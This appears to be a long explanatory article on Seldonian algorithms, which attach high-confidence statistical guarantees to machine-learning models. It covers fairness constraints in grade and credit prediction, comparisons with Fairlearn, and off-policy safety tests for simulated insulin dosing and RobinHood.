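With plenty of data, the search tends to settle on a model just inside the limit, because accuracy is often highest there. An admissions officer who sets a tolerance of 0.05 grade points may still prefer a gap of 0.01. Thomas and colleagues allow for this by adding an ordinary penalty on the gap to the objective during candidate selection. The user still has to choose the penalty's weight. A bad choice may make the model less accurate or more likely to fail the test, but the test still limits the chance of returning a model whose gap is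 above 0.05.

### Testing more than one candidate

If the user has only a few models in mind, the algorithm can test them all on the same data, without setting any aside for candidate selection. It divides δ by the number of candidates so that all the bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ. It can then return whichever passing model looks best. Thomas and colleagues did this for insulin dosing. They divided δ by one more than the number of proposed policies because the current policy's results also needed a bound. They used importance sampling to estimate each policy's effects from existing records.

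For a short list, this correction is fairly small. In the hospital example, testing ten candidates on 1,000 records raises the Hoeffding margin from 3.9 to 5.1 percentage points. Even a million candidates would raise it only to 9.2 points, slightly below the 10% limit. But a neural network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. Allowing for all of them would give a margin of more than 10,000 percentage points, although the harm rate cannot exceed 100%. Holding out data avoids this problem because the correction then depends only on the number of models tested on the held-out data.

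Researchers have also combined the two approaches. *CSPI-MT* uses one part of the data to choose a short list of cutoffs and tests them on the rest, with a correction for multiple tests. It starts the list with the cutoff most likely to pass, then adds cutoffs that appear to offer larger improvements. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) addresses a similar choice for language models that generate N responses and keep the one with the highest score. It computes lower confidence bounds on the improvement from each value of N. The bounds are built to hold simultaneously because the method uses the same data to compare the values and choose one. If no bound is above zero, it keeps N = 1, which is the existing policy.

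### Constraints built from several quantities

The formulas so far bound a single average, but many constraints combine several. Suppose a university again limits the gap between men's and women's false positive rates to 0.2.

The software turns the user's expression into a tree, with the two rates and the constant 0.2 at the ends of the branches. It starts with the confidence intervals for the rates and works up the tree, calculating at each step the range of results that the intervals allow. UMass's example uses a gap in squared error, but the method works the same way here.

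Suppose the observed rates on held-out data are 0.15 for men and 0.10 for women, and δ is 0.05. Each rate gets a two-sided interval with a 0.025 probability of missing the true value, so the probabilities add up to δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, each interval extends √(ln(2/0.025) / (2n)) on either side of the observed rate, where n is the number of relevant cases in that group. This is about 0.066 for 500 cases and 0.085 for 300.

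| Quantity | 500 cases per group | 300 cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| Men's rate | 0.084 to 0.216 | 0.065 to 0.235 |
| Women's rate | 0.034 to 0.166 | 0.015 to 0.185 |
| Men's rate minus women's | −0.082 to 0.182 | −0.121 to 0.221 |
| Absolute gap | 0 to 0.182 | 0 to 0.221 |
| g (absolute gap minus 0.2) | −0.2 to −0.018 | −0.2 to 0.021 |
| Output | The model | No Solution Found |

The software calculates the largest possible difference by subtracting the lowest plausible rate for women from the highest plausible rate for men. It calculates the smallest by subtracting the highest plausible rate for women from the lowest for men. It then takes the absolute value, which removes the negative part of the range and leaves an upper bound on the gap of about 0.18 with 500 cases and 0.22 with 300. The observed gap is 0.05 in both columns, so the results differ only because of the amount of data.

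Only students whose actual grades were below 3.0 count as cases. If half of each group had such grades, the university would need about 2,000 held-out students to get 500 cases per group.

This method is valid because the range at the top of the tree must contain the true g if both intervals at the bottom contain their true values. Each interval misses its true value with probability at most 0.025, so the probability that at least one misses is at most 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05, whether or not the intervals are independent.

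The way the software divides δ can determine whether a model passes. *Variants* describes a simple implementation that halves δ at every operator with two inputs. In the example, it would give half of δ to the constant 0.2, which has no uncertainty, and leave each rate with 0.0125. With 400 cases per group, the bound on the gap would be 0.209 and the model would fail. If the constant gets no share, the bound is 0.198 and the model passes. *Variants* also describes pooling the shares when the same quantity appears more than once. If one rate appears three times with shares of δ/2, δ/4 and δ/8, the software can compute a single interval for it using 7δ/8.

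The choice of interval matters even more. With t-test intervals, the bound for 300 cases per group would be about 0.14, and the model would pass comfortably.

Ratios work the same way. Suppose a model accepts 50% of men and 45% of women, and the smaller rate must be at least 0.8 times the larger. The observed ratio is 0.9. With 500 people per group, the Hoeffding intervals allow a ratio as low as 0.384/0.566, or about 0.68, so the model fails. A model with these observed rates would need about 2,840 people per group to pass.

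Bounds built this way are often looser than necessary because they assume that every quantity could be at its least favorable value at the same time, which is unlikely. For the gap in false positive rates, the software could instead pair each man with a woman and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the differences. With 300 pairs, pairing would lower the bound from 0.221 to 0.207. But intervals let a user write a new expression without anyone having to work out a new formula.

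### Several constraints at once

When the user sets several constraints, the safety test computes a bound for each and returns the candidate only if every bound is zero or less. The proof above applies to each constraint separately, even though all the tests use the same held-out data.

A user who wants all the constraints to hold at once with 95% probability can divide the allowed 0.05 probability of failure among them. With five constraints, each gets 0.01, and the Hoeffding margin for 1,000 records rises from 3.9 to 4.8 percentage points. The wider margin and the additional tests both make the algorithm more likely to return No Solution Found.

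The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C* runs an example with two constraints. The program generates 1,000 points, with Y equal to X plus random noise, and fits a line to them. The line's mean squared error must be at most 2.0 and at least 1.25, with δ set to 0.1 for each constraint. The lower limit is deliberately set above the best line's error of 1, so the algorithm has to return a less accurate line. A real safety limit can conflict with accuracy in the same way.

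The program used 400 points for candidate selection and chose a line with a slope of about 0.17, although the best slope is 1. The line's error was 1.56 on the candidate data and 1.61 on the held-out data. The safety test's upper bounds on the two g values were −0.245 for the lower limit and −0.271 for the upper limit. Both bounds were negative, so the program returned the line. They correspond to an error between about 1.50 and 1.73.

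Because the tutorial's data are artificial, the answer can be checked against this line's true mean squared error, which is about 1.71. The line's error was lower than that on both samples, but the upper confidence bound was above it.

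## Does the method prevent unfair predictions?

In published experiments, Seldonian algorithms have kept unfairness within the user's limit at least as often as the guarantee requires, with little loss of accuracy once they had enough data. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the researchers who developed the method.

### Predicting grades

In the first large test, in 2019, Thomas and colleagues used data from 43,303 Brazilian students to predict grades from nine entrance exams. They set a limit of 0.05 grade points on the gap in average prediction error between men and women, with δ set to 0.05.

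They ran three standard methods: linear regression, a neural network with ten hidden units, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They also ran linear regression with a penalty on the gap, and quasi-Seldonian linear regression with and without such a penalty.

| Method | Size of the gap (grade points) |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
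| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Linear regression, penalty weight 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Linear regression, penalty weight 1 | 0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression, penalty weight 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression, penalty weight 1 | 0.01 |

The three standard methods all favored men. Most grades in these data lie toward the top of the four-point scale, so a gap of 0.27 matters more than it would if grades were spread evenly across the scale.

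The quasi-Seldonian models did not use a student's gender when making a prediction. They could still shrink the gap because, for a linear model, it depends only on group averages:

gap = Σ wⱼ (women's average score on exam j − men's) − (women's average grade − men's),

where wⱼ is the weight on exam j. Moving weight toward exams on which women do relatively well raises their predictions compared with men's. The resulting weights are no longer the ones with the smallest squared error, so the model loses some accuracy. Thomas and colleagues found that the loss was slight. They also warn against reading the smaller gap as a sign that predictions became more accurate for everyone.

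An ordinary penalty with a weight of 1 did almost as well on average. Thomas and colleagues infer from the error bars that it would still break the limit in more than 5% of runs. The larger difficulty is that a user would have to know to choose 1, since a weight of 0.1 barely changed the gap. The quasi-Seldonian version stayed within the limit at either weight.

This experiment measures the size of the gap better than it tests the 95% guarantee. Thomas and colleagues trained each method 43,303 times, each time leaving out a different student and predicting that student's grade, so any two training sets were almost identical. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms returned a model every time, but those runs are weak evidence of what would happen with a new sample of students.

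### Five definitions of fairness

In a second task, the model predicted whether a student's GPA would be at least 3.0. Thomas and colleagues tested five fairness constraints on this task, one at a time.

A made-up classifier shows how the definitions differ. Suppose 400 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 women reach 3.0. The classifier wrongly predicts failure for 10% of the successful men and 35% of the successful women (its false negative rates). It wrongly predicts success for 30% of the men and 15% of the women who fall short (its false positive rates). Overall, it predicts success for 54% of men and 45% of women.

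| Definition | This classifier | Limit in 2019 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | 0.45 / 0.54 = 0.83 | At least 0.8 | Pass |
| Demographic parity | 0.54 − 0.45 = 0.09 | At most 0.15 | Pass |
| Equal opportunity | 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 | At most 0.2 | Fail |
| Predictive equality | 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 | At most 0.2 | Pass |
| Equalized odds | 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40 | At most 0.35 | Fail |

Disparate impact and demographic parity depend only on the predictions, while the other three also depend on the grades students later earned. The limit for disparate impact follows a rule that a California advisory committee developed in 1971, under which an employer who hires half of its male applicants must hire at least 40% of its female applicants. Thomas and colleagues caution that the machine-learning version of disparate impact does not always match the legal concept.

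The researchers chose the limits for illustration, and some are loose. The equal opportunity limit, for example, would allow a classifier that misses 10% of capable men and 30% of capable women. A university that wanted stricter fairness would need a smaller tolerance and probably more data.

### Comparison with Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints

Thomas and colleagues compared their classifiers with several standard linear methods and two designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Fairlearn, an open-source library that began at Microsoft, trains a classifier subject to limits on quantities such as error rates. Fairness Constraints, by Zafar and colleagues, limits the covariance between group membership and the model's predictions, as a substitute for disparate impact, which is harder to optimize directly.

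This experiment was a better test of the guarantee than the regression experiment. The researchers ran 250 trials at each of several training-set sizes. In each trial, they trained a model on a random sample of students and evaluated it on a larger sample of the remaining students.

The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian versions each broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition of fairness and sample size. The standard methods usually broke it, however much data they had. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints stayed within some limits but broke others, especially with small samples.

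The paper has graphs, but no tables, of accuracy and the share of runs that returned a model. With small samples, the Seldonian algorithms often returned no model, and some of the models they did return were less accurate. With enough data, they consistently returned models about as accurate as the best alternatives, many of which broke the limit.

Some of the baselines' failures were to be expected. The 2019 version of Fairlearn supported only demographic parity and equalized odds. For the other three definitions, Thomas and colleagues had it enforce equalized odds instead, with tolerances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The tolerance of 1 imposed no limit, because two rates can't differ by more than 1. Fairness Constraints was designed only to address disparate impact. Failures on definitions that a method doesn't support show that it is inflexible, which matters to a user who wants one of those definitions,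 but they don't show that it performs badly on the definitions it does support.

Both methods failed even on fairness definitions they were built for. With small samples, Fairlearn often broke the limit on demographic parity, and Fairness Constraints often broke the limit on disparate impact. Sampling error can cause this even without overfitting, because a model that only just meets a limit on its training data has roughly an even chance of breaking it in the wider population.

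Small samples also make the Seldonian algorithms look better, because every No Solution Found counts as a success and the baselines could not return that result. Fairlearn followed by the same safety test would have been a fairer comparison. Thomas and colleagues suggest using Fairlearn as a component of a Seldonian algorithm but did not test that combination, so their experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from the safety test alone and how much from their way of choosing candidates.

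Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* repeats the comparison with the toolkit's quasi-Seldonian algorithm and a newer version of Fairlearn, 0.7.0. The tutorial runs 50 trials per sample size and sets a demographic parity limit of 0.2. The newer Fairlearn came close to the best possible accuracy with almost any amount of data, which the 2019 version never did, so that part of the original comparison is out of date. But it still broke the limits, and it broke the disparate impact limit with high probability at most sample sizes. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed the most data and was the only method that always stayed within the limits. At any one sample size, 50 trials without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 6%.

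All of these results come from one university's records, and Thomas and colleagues present them as proof of principle. The records cover only students who enrolled, whereas an admissions office would use the model on all applicants. The guarantee does not automatically extend to that larger group.

### Loan applications

Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D* applies the toolkit to a much smaller problem, classifying 1,000 people in a German credit data set as high or low credit risks. The constraint limits disparate impact between men and women, with a stricter threshold of 0.9 and δ = 0.05. The algorithm reserves 60% of the data for the safety test.

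The developers ran 50 trials at each of 15 sample sizes, from one record to 1,000. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never broke the limit. Logistic regression, a standard classification method, often did, and so did Fairlearn at all four settings the developers tried. With samples near 1,000 records, the quasi-Seldonian models performed almost as well as logistic regression, but some runs ended in No Solution Found even at 1,000.

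The first version of this comparison was slightly unfair to Fairlearn, which compares each group with the average for everyone instead of comparing men directly with women. The developers therefore changed the toolkit's constraint to match Fairlearn's and reran the experiment, with very similar results.

A classifier that assigned ratings by coin flip also never broke the limit, because it gave men and women the same chance of a high-risk rating. A low violation rate is therefore worth little unless the model is also accurate.

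The example also shows that whether a model passes can depend on which prediction is labeled "positive." Here the label means high risk, so the limit applies to the unfavorable outcome. Suppose a model rates 20% of men and 25% of women as high risk. The ratio is 0.8, which breaks the limit. If the bank applied the same limit to low-risk ratings, the rates would be 80% for men and 75% for women. The ratio would be about 0.94, and the same model would pass.

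To check whether a returned model really met the limit, the developers treated the 1,000 people as the entire population and drew training samples from them with replacement. This tests the algorithm's statistics under ideal conditions, but not how the model would treat applicants outside the data set. Seldonian ML describes the resulting failure rates only as reasonable estimates.

### Fair predictions with unequal consequences

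A model can satisfy one of the five definitions and still leave one group worse off later. In *Beyond Prediction*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2025) studied this with two sets of real records. One described young people leaving foster care in the United States, and the model predicted who would find a full-time job. The other described 250,000 people who had applied for loans, and the model predicted who would fall seriously behind on payments.

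The researchers simulated how each prediction would affect the person's later welfare, for example because a favorable prediction made financial aid more likely. They then required that no group fare worse on average than under the existing model. The groups were two racial groups in the foster-care data and two age groups in the loan data. For each group, the method was allowed a 10% chance of violating the requirement.

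They trained Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and quasi-Seldonian classifiers to satisfy the standard definitions, and ran 500 trials. These models failed the requirement for at least one group and met it only occasionally, if ever, for the other. The researchers' own Seldonian algorithm, Theia, constrains the later outcomes themselves, which it estimates by importance sampling from records of an earlier model's decisions. Every model it returned met both requirements. In the foster-care experiment, Theia was about 90% accurate with small samples, slightly below the other methods, and caught up as the data grew. It needed an eighth of the available data to return a model in 90% of runs.

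This comparison favors Theia, since only its constraints referred to the outcomes that the researchers measured. Still, the failure of the quasi-Seldonian classifiers shows that their guarantee, which covered the definition of fairness in the constraint, did not protect against a different kind of unfairness.

### Other methods with guarantees

Seldonian algorithms are no longer the only fairness methods with high-confidence guarantees, although two literature reviews cited by Hoag and colleagues in 2023 had found no others. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) presents methods that let the user choose how often a model should meet its limit. One of its experiments sets a limit on demographic parity in the Adult data set, a standard benchmark for predicting income. Imposing the limit only on the training data produced models that met it too rarely.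 Using separate data to adjust the penalty weights helped only marginally and made the error rate more variable. The paper's methods met the limit about as often as requested, at settings from 60% to 95%.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a Seldonian algorithm with another method that certifies fairness. In the paper's scenario, an organization converts personal data into numerical summaries, called representations, for other people to use in their own models. The organization wants to limit the gap in positive predictions between groups for every model anyone might build on those summaries.

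Their algorithm, FRG, trains an adversary, a model that predicts a person's group from the summary. The safety test measures the gap in the adversary's predictions on held-out data. If the best possible adversary cannot produce a gap above the limit, no other model can. The proof assumes access to that best adversary, but in practice the researchers can only try to approximate it, so a stronger adversary could reveal a gap that the test missed.

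Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods on three data sets, with δ at 0.1 and 20 trials per setting. They tuned every method to meet the limit on separate validation data where possible. Four of the six still had a substantial probability of breaking the limit on test data for the same task. This is good evidence that a check on held-out data needs a margin for sampling error.

FRG met the limit in at least 90% of trials and returned a model in at least 90%. FARE, the competing method with a certificate, also met the limit reliably. But its certified bounds were often several times larger than the limit the researchers wanted, and predictions made from FRG's summaries tended to be more accurate, especially under tight limits. The number of trials is small for judging a 10% failure probability, since 20 trials without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of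 up to about 14%. The comparison is also not independent, because Thomas and Hoag are among FRG's creators.

*PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) takes a different approach, building a statistical bound on unfairness into training so that the algorithm outputs the bound with the model. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) compares methods that certify individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar predictions. Those results don't carry over to gaps between groups. No one outside the Seldonian group appears to have published a direct comparison of its algorithms with these alternatives.

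### Use outside research

There also seems to be no documented case of an organization using a Seldonian algorithm to make its decisions about people fairer. The only toolkit users Hoag and colleagues reported in 2023 were six groups of computer science graduate students at the University of Massachusetts. Seldonian ML's home page lists research papers and possible applications, including lending, résumé screening and criminal justice, but no bank, employer or court that has adopted the method. The code is open source, so an organization could be using it without announcing it.

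## How does it work for treatments and other decisions?

Seldonian algorithms can also choose treatments, advertisements and other actions, but the safety test then has less information to use. A university can test any grade predictor on old records because it knows what grade each student earned, whatever the model predicts. A hospital can't test a new dosing rule this way because its records show only what happened after the doses the old rule chose. If a patient took 6 units of insulin before lunch and had normal blood sugar all afternoon, nobody knows what 9 units would have done.

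The hospital wants to know whether the new policy is safe before trying it on patients, so Seldonian algorithms for decisions estimate its effects from the old policy's records. They usually do this with importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded choices that the new policy would make more often than the old one did.

### Estimating one policy from another's records

Suppose an insulin pump has a low and a high setting and picks one at random each day. A hospital has 1,000 days of records and is considering a new policy that would use the high setting more often.

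| Setting | Days | Days with low blood sugar | Old probability | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| High | 200 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

Under the old policy, 80 of 1,000 days (8%) were bad, 40 on each setting. The new policy would use the high setting three times as often and the low setting half as often, so each bad day on the high setting counts three times and each bad day on the low setting counts half. The estimate for the new policy is (40 × 0.5 + 40 × 3) / 1,000, or 14%.

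To see why this works, let π₀(a) be the old policy's probability of choosing action a, π(a) the new policy's probability, and X the outcome. Then

E[X | π] = Σ π(a)·E[X | a] = Σ π₀(a)·(π(a)/π₀(a))·E[X | a] = E[w·X | π₀],

where the sums run over all actions and w = π(a)/π₀(a) is the weight. The middle step just multiplies and divides by π₀(a). If the choice depends on the patient's condition, the same formula applies with the probabilities for a patient in that condition.

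The old policy must have varied its choices, with known probabilities. As Thomas and colleagues point out, a patient who has used the same settings every day provides no evidence about other settings. An action the old policy never took is especially dangerous if the hospital counts harms. No recorded day includes that action, so the weighted total leaves out any harm it would cause, and the new policy looks safer than it is.

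### Why long sequences are harder

Many policies make a series of decisions, each affecting the next. The weight for a whole record is then the product of the weights for its decisions:

W = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ), for t from 1 to T,

where sₜ is the situation at step t and T is the number of decisions. The patient's body responds to a given dose in the same way under either policy, so those unknown probabilities cancel and only the policies' own choices remain.

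If the pump chose a setting at each of three meals, a day with three high settings would have a weight of 27, and a day with three low ones would have a weight of 0.125. The average weight is always 1, but the spread grows quickly with the number of decisions. For one decision, the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² = 2. For T independent decisions it is 2ᵀ, so the variance is 2ᵀ − 1.

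| Decisions per record | Variance of the weight | Largest possible weight | Records needed for a standard error of 0.1 in the average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 100 |
| 3 | 7 | 27 | 700 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 59,049 | 102,300 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 3.5 billion | 105 million |

With 20 decisions, a typical record has 16 low settings and four high ones, and its weight is about 0.001. The estimate depends almost entirely on a few very rare records.

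Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, met this problem in mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each record had 20 decisions and a score between 0 and 1. Among 100,000 records the average weighted score was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was around 2.5 billion. They compared four ways of computing a number that the new policy's true average score would exceed with 95% confidence:

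| Method | Lower bound on the average score |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality, which also uses the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the whole sample distribution | 0.055 |
| Their new inequality | 0.154 |

No policy can score below zero, so the top two bounds are uninformative. The new method reduces every weighted score above a cutoff to the cutoff, and the best cutoff here was about 100. This can lower the true average but never raise it, so a lower bound on the trimmed average is also a lower bound on the original. The method chooses the cutoff using a twentieth of the data and computes the bound from the rest.

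Trimming is safe only for scores where higher is better. If the hospital trimmed a count of bad days, it would discard evidence of harm. It should instead count the days without low blood sugar and put a lower bound on their frequency. Counting good days also makes untried actions less dangerous, because an action missing from the records contributes no good days and the new policy looks worse than it is.

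### Constraints relative to the current policy

For decisions, the behavioral constraint usually compares the new policy with the one in use:

g = E[r′(H) | old policy] − E[r′(H) | new policy].

Here r′(H) is again the user's score for a day's record, −1 if the day was bad and 0 if not. The 14% policy has g = −0.08 − (−0.14) = 0.06, which is unacceptable. A policy that used the high setting on 10% of days would cause low blood sugar on 6.5% of all days. Its g is −0.015, which is acceptable, but the algorithm still has to establish this from the data.

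The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues built in 2019 bounds the old and new policies' results separately. It accepts the new policy only if that policy's worst plausible result is at least as good as the old policy's best plausible result. With the 1,000 days above and δ = 0.05, the frequency of low blood sugar could be as high as 8.0% under the new policy and as low as 6.3% under the old one, so the algorithm would return No Solution Found. It would typically need about 4,400 days, or 12 years, to accept this improvement.

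A test could avoid most of that wait by computing the difference between the policies for each day and putting a single bound on the average difference. This works because the same lucky or unlucky days affect both estimates. By the same normal approximation, the test would take only about 125 days, although the approximation is rough when so few of the days are bad.

Until a new policy passes, the algorithm returns No Solution Found and the patient stays on the current one.

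### The simulated diabetes experiment

People with type 1 diabetes do not produce enough insulin, so they inject it to keep their blood sugar from rising too high. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, or low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues tested a quasi-Seldonian algorithm that adjusts the insulin dose before meals.

The patients were simulated. The researchers used the type 1 diabetes metabolic simulator (T1DMS), which the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests. Their main experiment used one of its simulated adults, who ate three meals a day of random sizes at random times. The policy was a simple dose calculator:

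dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR.

CF and CR have to be tuned for each patient. The target blood sugar was 108 milligrams per deciliter. If a patient's blood sugar is 168 before a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CF of 12 and a CR of 10 give a dose of (168 − 108)/12 + 60/10 = 11 units. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises the dose to about 12. For this simulated adult, a CR near 10 worked well, while 8.5 led to frequent hypoglycemia.

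The researchers imagined a physician who allows CR to vary between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. Each day's settings were drawn at random from this range. The algorithm could replace the full range with one of 27 narrower ones, each covering a quarter of it. Because the settings stayed fixed all day, the weights did not multiply from meal to meal. The basic estimate for a narrower range was the average over the days whose settings fell inside it, so after 150 days each narrower range had about 38 days of evidence.

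The objective penalized blood sugar for being away from the target at each minute of the day, by an amount proportional to the squared distance and twice as large below the target as above it. The constraint used only the part for low readings:

penalty = (blood sugar − 108)² / 1,623, if blood sugar is below 108.

The penalty is 0.04 for a reading of 100, 0.89 for 70, and 2.07 for 50. The average penalty must not increase, with δ = 0.05. After the correction for testing all 27 ranges on the same data, each t-test bound had a failure probability of 0.05/28, or about 0.2%.

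For comparison, the researchers ran the same method without the constraint, so it always returned the range with the best estimated objective. They ran 200 trials of each method, using between five days and a year of data.

| | Quasi-Seldonian algorithm | Same method without the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a new policy | Sometimes from one month, always by about five months | Always |
| Increased low blood sugar | In none of the 200 trials | Often with little data, in at most about 5% of trials by 75 days |

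The unconstrained method made this mistake even though its objective already penalized low blood sugar twice as heavily as high. A larger penalty would not have fixed it, because with few days of data the method sometimes chose policies that scored worse than the old one on that objective.

The paper equates five months with roughly 180 days, which is closer to six months. Thomas and colleagues reported three to six months in their 2017 preprint. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return policies frequently at about 75 days, around the time the unconstrained method became fairly safe. Thomas and colleagues take this as a sign that the guarantee adds little delay. It also means much of the safety benefit came from leaving the treatment unchanged while data were scarce.

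The result depended somewhat on a noise-reduction technique. The researchers used a different simulated patient to roughly predict each day's outcome, then corrected the estimates for the predictable part. Without this correction, the algorithm returned harmful policies more often, though still in well under 5% of trials.

### Other limits and other patients

The new policies reduced low blood sugar but often increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not cover. The researchers then reran the experiment with a limit on high blood sugar instead. No candidate range could improve the objective without breaking this limit, and the algorithm returned No Solution Found in every trial.

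Another version of the constraint counted only the time spent at or below 70 milligrams per deciliter. The algorithm still met the limit but needed more data, probably because the original penalty also used information from mildly low readings. Under the initial policy, the patient spent only about 1% of the time, or 15 minutes a day, at or below 70.

These additional experiments used 32 trials instead of 200. The researchers also repeated them on all ten simulated adults, without adjusting the starting range for each one. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm's failure rate stayed well below 5% for every patient and constraint, while the unconstrained method often made things worse. For any one patient, 32 trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. The main experiment provides stronger evidence because the corresponding figure for its 200 trials is 1.5%.

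### From simulation to patients

The 2019 simulation left out physical activity, which strongly affects blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues suggest a more accurate model of the delay between an injection and the change that a pump measures. Their calculator did not account for insulin still active from earlier doses, and the background insulin dose stayed constant.

Thomas and colleagues say that a clinical version would probably need a more sophisticated calculator that could also adjust the target and the background dose. Medical experts would have to decide what to optimize and what counts as harm, for example whether a slight increase in mild hypoglycemia is acceptable in return for much less high blood sugar. The researchers would then want further simulations with the exact calculator, algorithm and constraints intended for patients. Insulin controllers built on other principles were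 already in clinical use, and the researchers see their method as a way to tune such systems for individuals.

Collecting the data is risky. For the first months, the simulated patient followed randomly chosen settings, some of which caused frequent hypoglycemia. The guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm returns afterwards. The random settings also served as the "current policy" in the constraint, so the new policy had to be no worse than an average that included dangerous doses. A physician who already had a good fixed setting would need a stricter comparison.

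The test also treats days as independent. Thomas and colleagues note that repeated moderate hypoglycemia makes people less able to notice the next episode, so a real patient's bad week could affect the weeks that follow.

### Improving a policy in small steps

The diabetes algorithm chose from a short list, but its 2015 precursor, high-confidence policy improvement, searches for a new policy. Thomas and colleagues used a fifth of the records to find a candidate policy and the rest to test it.

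To keep the search from overfitting when there are few records, the method can follow the candidate policy with probability α and the current policy otherwise. It chooses α by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on part of the training data and checking the result on the rest.

Mixing also makes the new policy much easier to evaluate. In the insulin pump example, an α of 0.1 changes the weights from 0.5 and 3 to 0.95 and 1.2. Over 20 decisions, the variance of the weight falls from about a million to 0.22. The drawback is that the new policy hardly changes the pump's behavior.

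A user can make larger changes by repeating the process, collecting new records under each new policy, but the risk of error grows with each round. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ, capped at 1. With a δ of 5%, the risk over ten rounds could be as high as 50%.

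The method can compute its lower bound with the trimmed inequality above, a t-test, or the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times. Thomas and colleagues compared the three on artificial data with occasional very large values, as weighted scores tend to have. In 100,000 trials at each sample size, the trimmed inequality's 95% bound was never wrong. The t-test was too cautious with small samples, but its error rate approached the permitted 5% as the sample grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at every sample size.

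The t-test gave a cautious lower bound here because the rare values were high. When used for an upper bound on rare harms, it can give a bound that is too low.

Advertising was the main practical application. The evaluation paper used data from a Fortune 50 company's website to train a simulator of its visitors. In the simulator, the policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. Thomas and colleagues report that only 0.38% of random choices led to a click, so most visitors' records contained no clicks. A company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can still collect enough records, but a single patient produces only one record a day.

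### RobinHood

*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier and colleagues, 2019) introduced RobinHood, which extends the approach to fairness in decisions. A contextual bandit is a problem with one decision per person, such as whether to approve a loan, where the records show the outcome only for the action taken. Because each person gets only one decision, importance sampling doesn't multiply many weights together, so it needs far less data than it does for long sequences of decisions.

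RobinHood accepts typed fairness constraints and tests them the way the classification algorithm does, but estimates each quantity by importance sampling. Metevier and colleagues proved that the probability of No Solution Found approaches zero as the data grow, if some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin and certain technical conditions hold. The proof does not establish how much data this takes.

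They tested RobinHood on tutoring, loan approval and criminal recidivism. For the tutoring experiment, they invented an arithmetic operation, A$B, which means rounding A/10 up to a whole number and multiplying the result by B. For example, 16$4 is 2 × 4 = 8. Volunteers read one of several tutorials and answered ten questions. One tutorial explained the operation clearly, another explained it confusingly, and a third was deliberately biased, giving men a correct definition and women a wrong one.

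The three-tutorial experiment used records from 1,403 women and 1,178 men, reweighted to represent a population that was 80% male. In such a population, a policy can raise the average score while failing most women. If the biased tutorial gave men an average of 90% and women 10%, the overall average would be 74%, higher than if a tutorial gave everyone 70%.

Across the three applications, RobinHood kept its failure rate within the permitted level and needed a reasonable amount of data to return policies. Some of the tests were not very demanding. One loan experiment allowed the approval rates for men and women to differ by up to 0.23, and ordinary methods soon met this limit too because the most profitable policies happened to satisfy it. In another experiment, the researchers used a simulated reward fitted to the loan data to compare RobinHood with methods that learn while making decisions.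 They acknowledged that this comparison was not entirely fair because RobinHood was designed to learn from existing records.

RobinHood also allows constraints that compare each group's result with the best possible for that group. Metevier and colleagues give the example of a program that teaches personal finance in Maryland and Mississippi. Average income in 2015 was $75,847 in Maryland and $40,593 in Mississippi, and no tutorial could be expected to close that gap. A more sensible constraint would require average income in each state to be within $500 of what the best available tutorial could achieve there.

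Nobody knows which tutorial is best, so the algorithm needs an upper bound on the best achievable income. It can compute a 95% upper bound for every tutorial and take the highest. This needs no correction for the number of tutorials, because the highest bound can be too low only if the bound for the best tutorial is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected to calling the returned policies "fair". The reviewer thought the paper's contribution was a way to make models satisfy statistical properties, such as fairness measures.

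### Later work

Researchers have since looked for alternatives to importance sampling, which has high variance. Seldonian ML lists a method that learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, along with work on environments that change over time and on protection against corrupted records. It also lists sepsis treatment as a possible application. Thomas lists *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, a 2021 paper with Satija, Pineau and Laroche on improving policies under safety constraints when the number of possible situations is finite.

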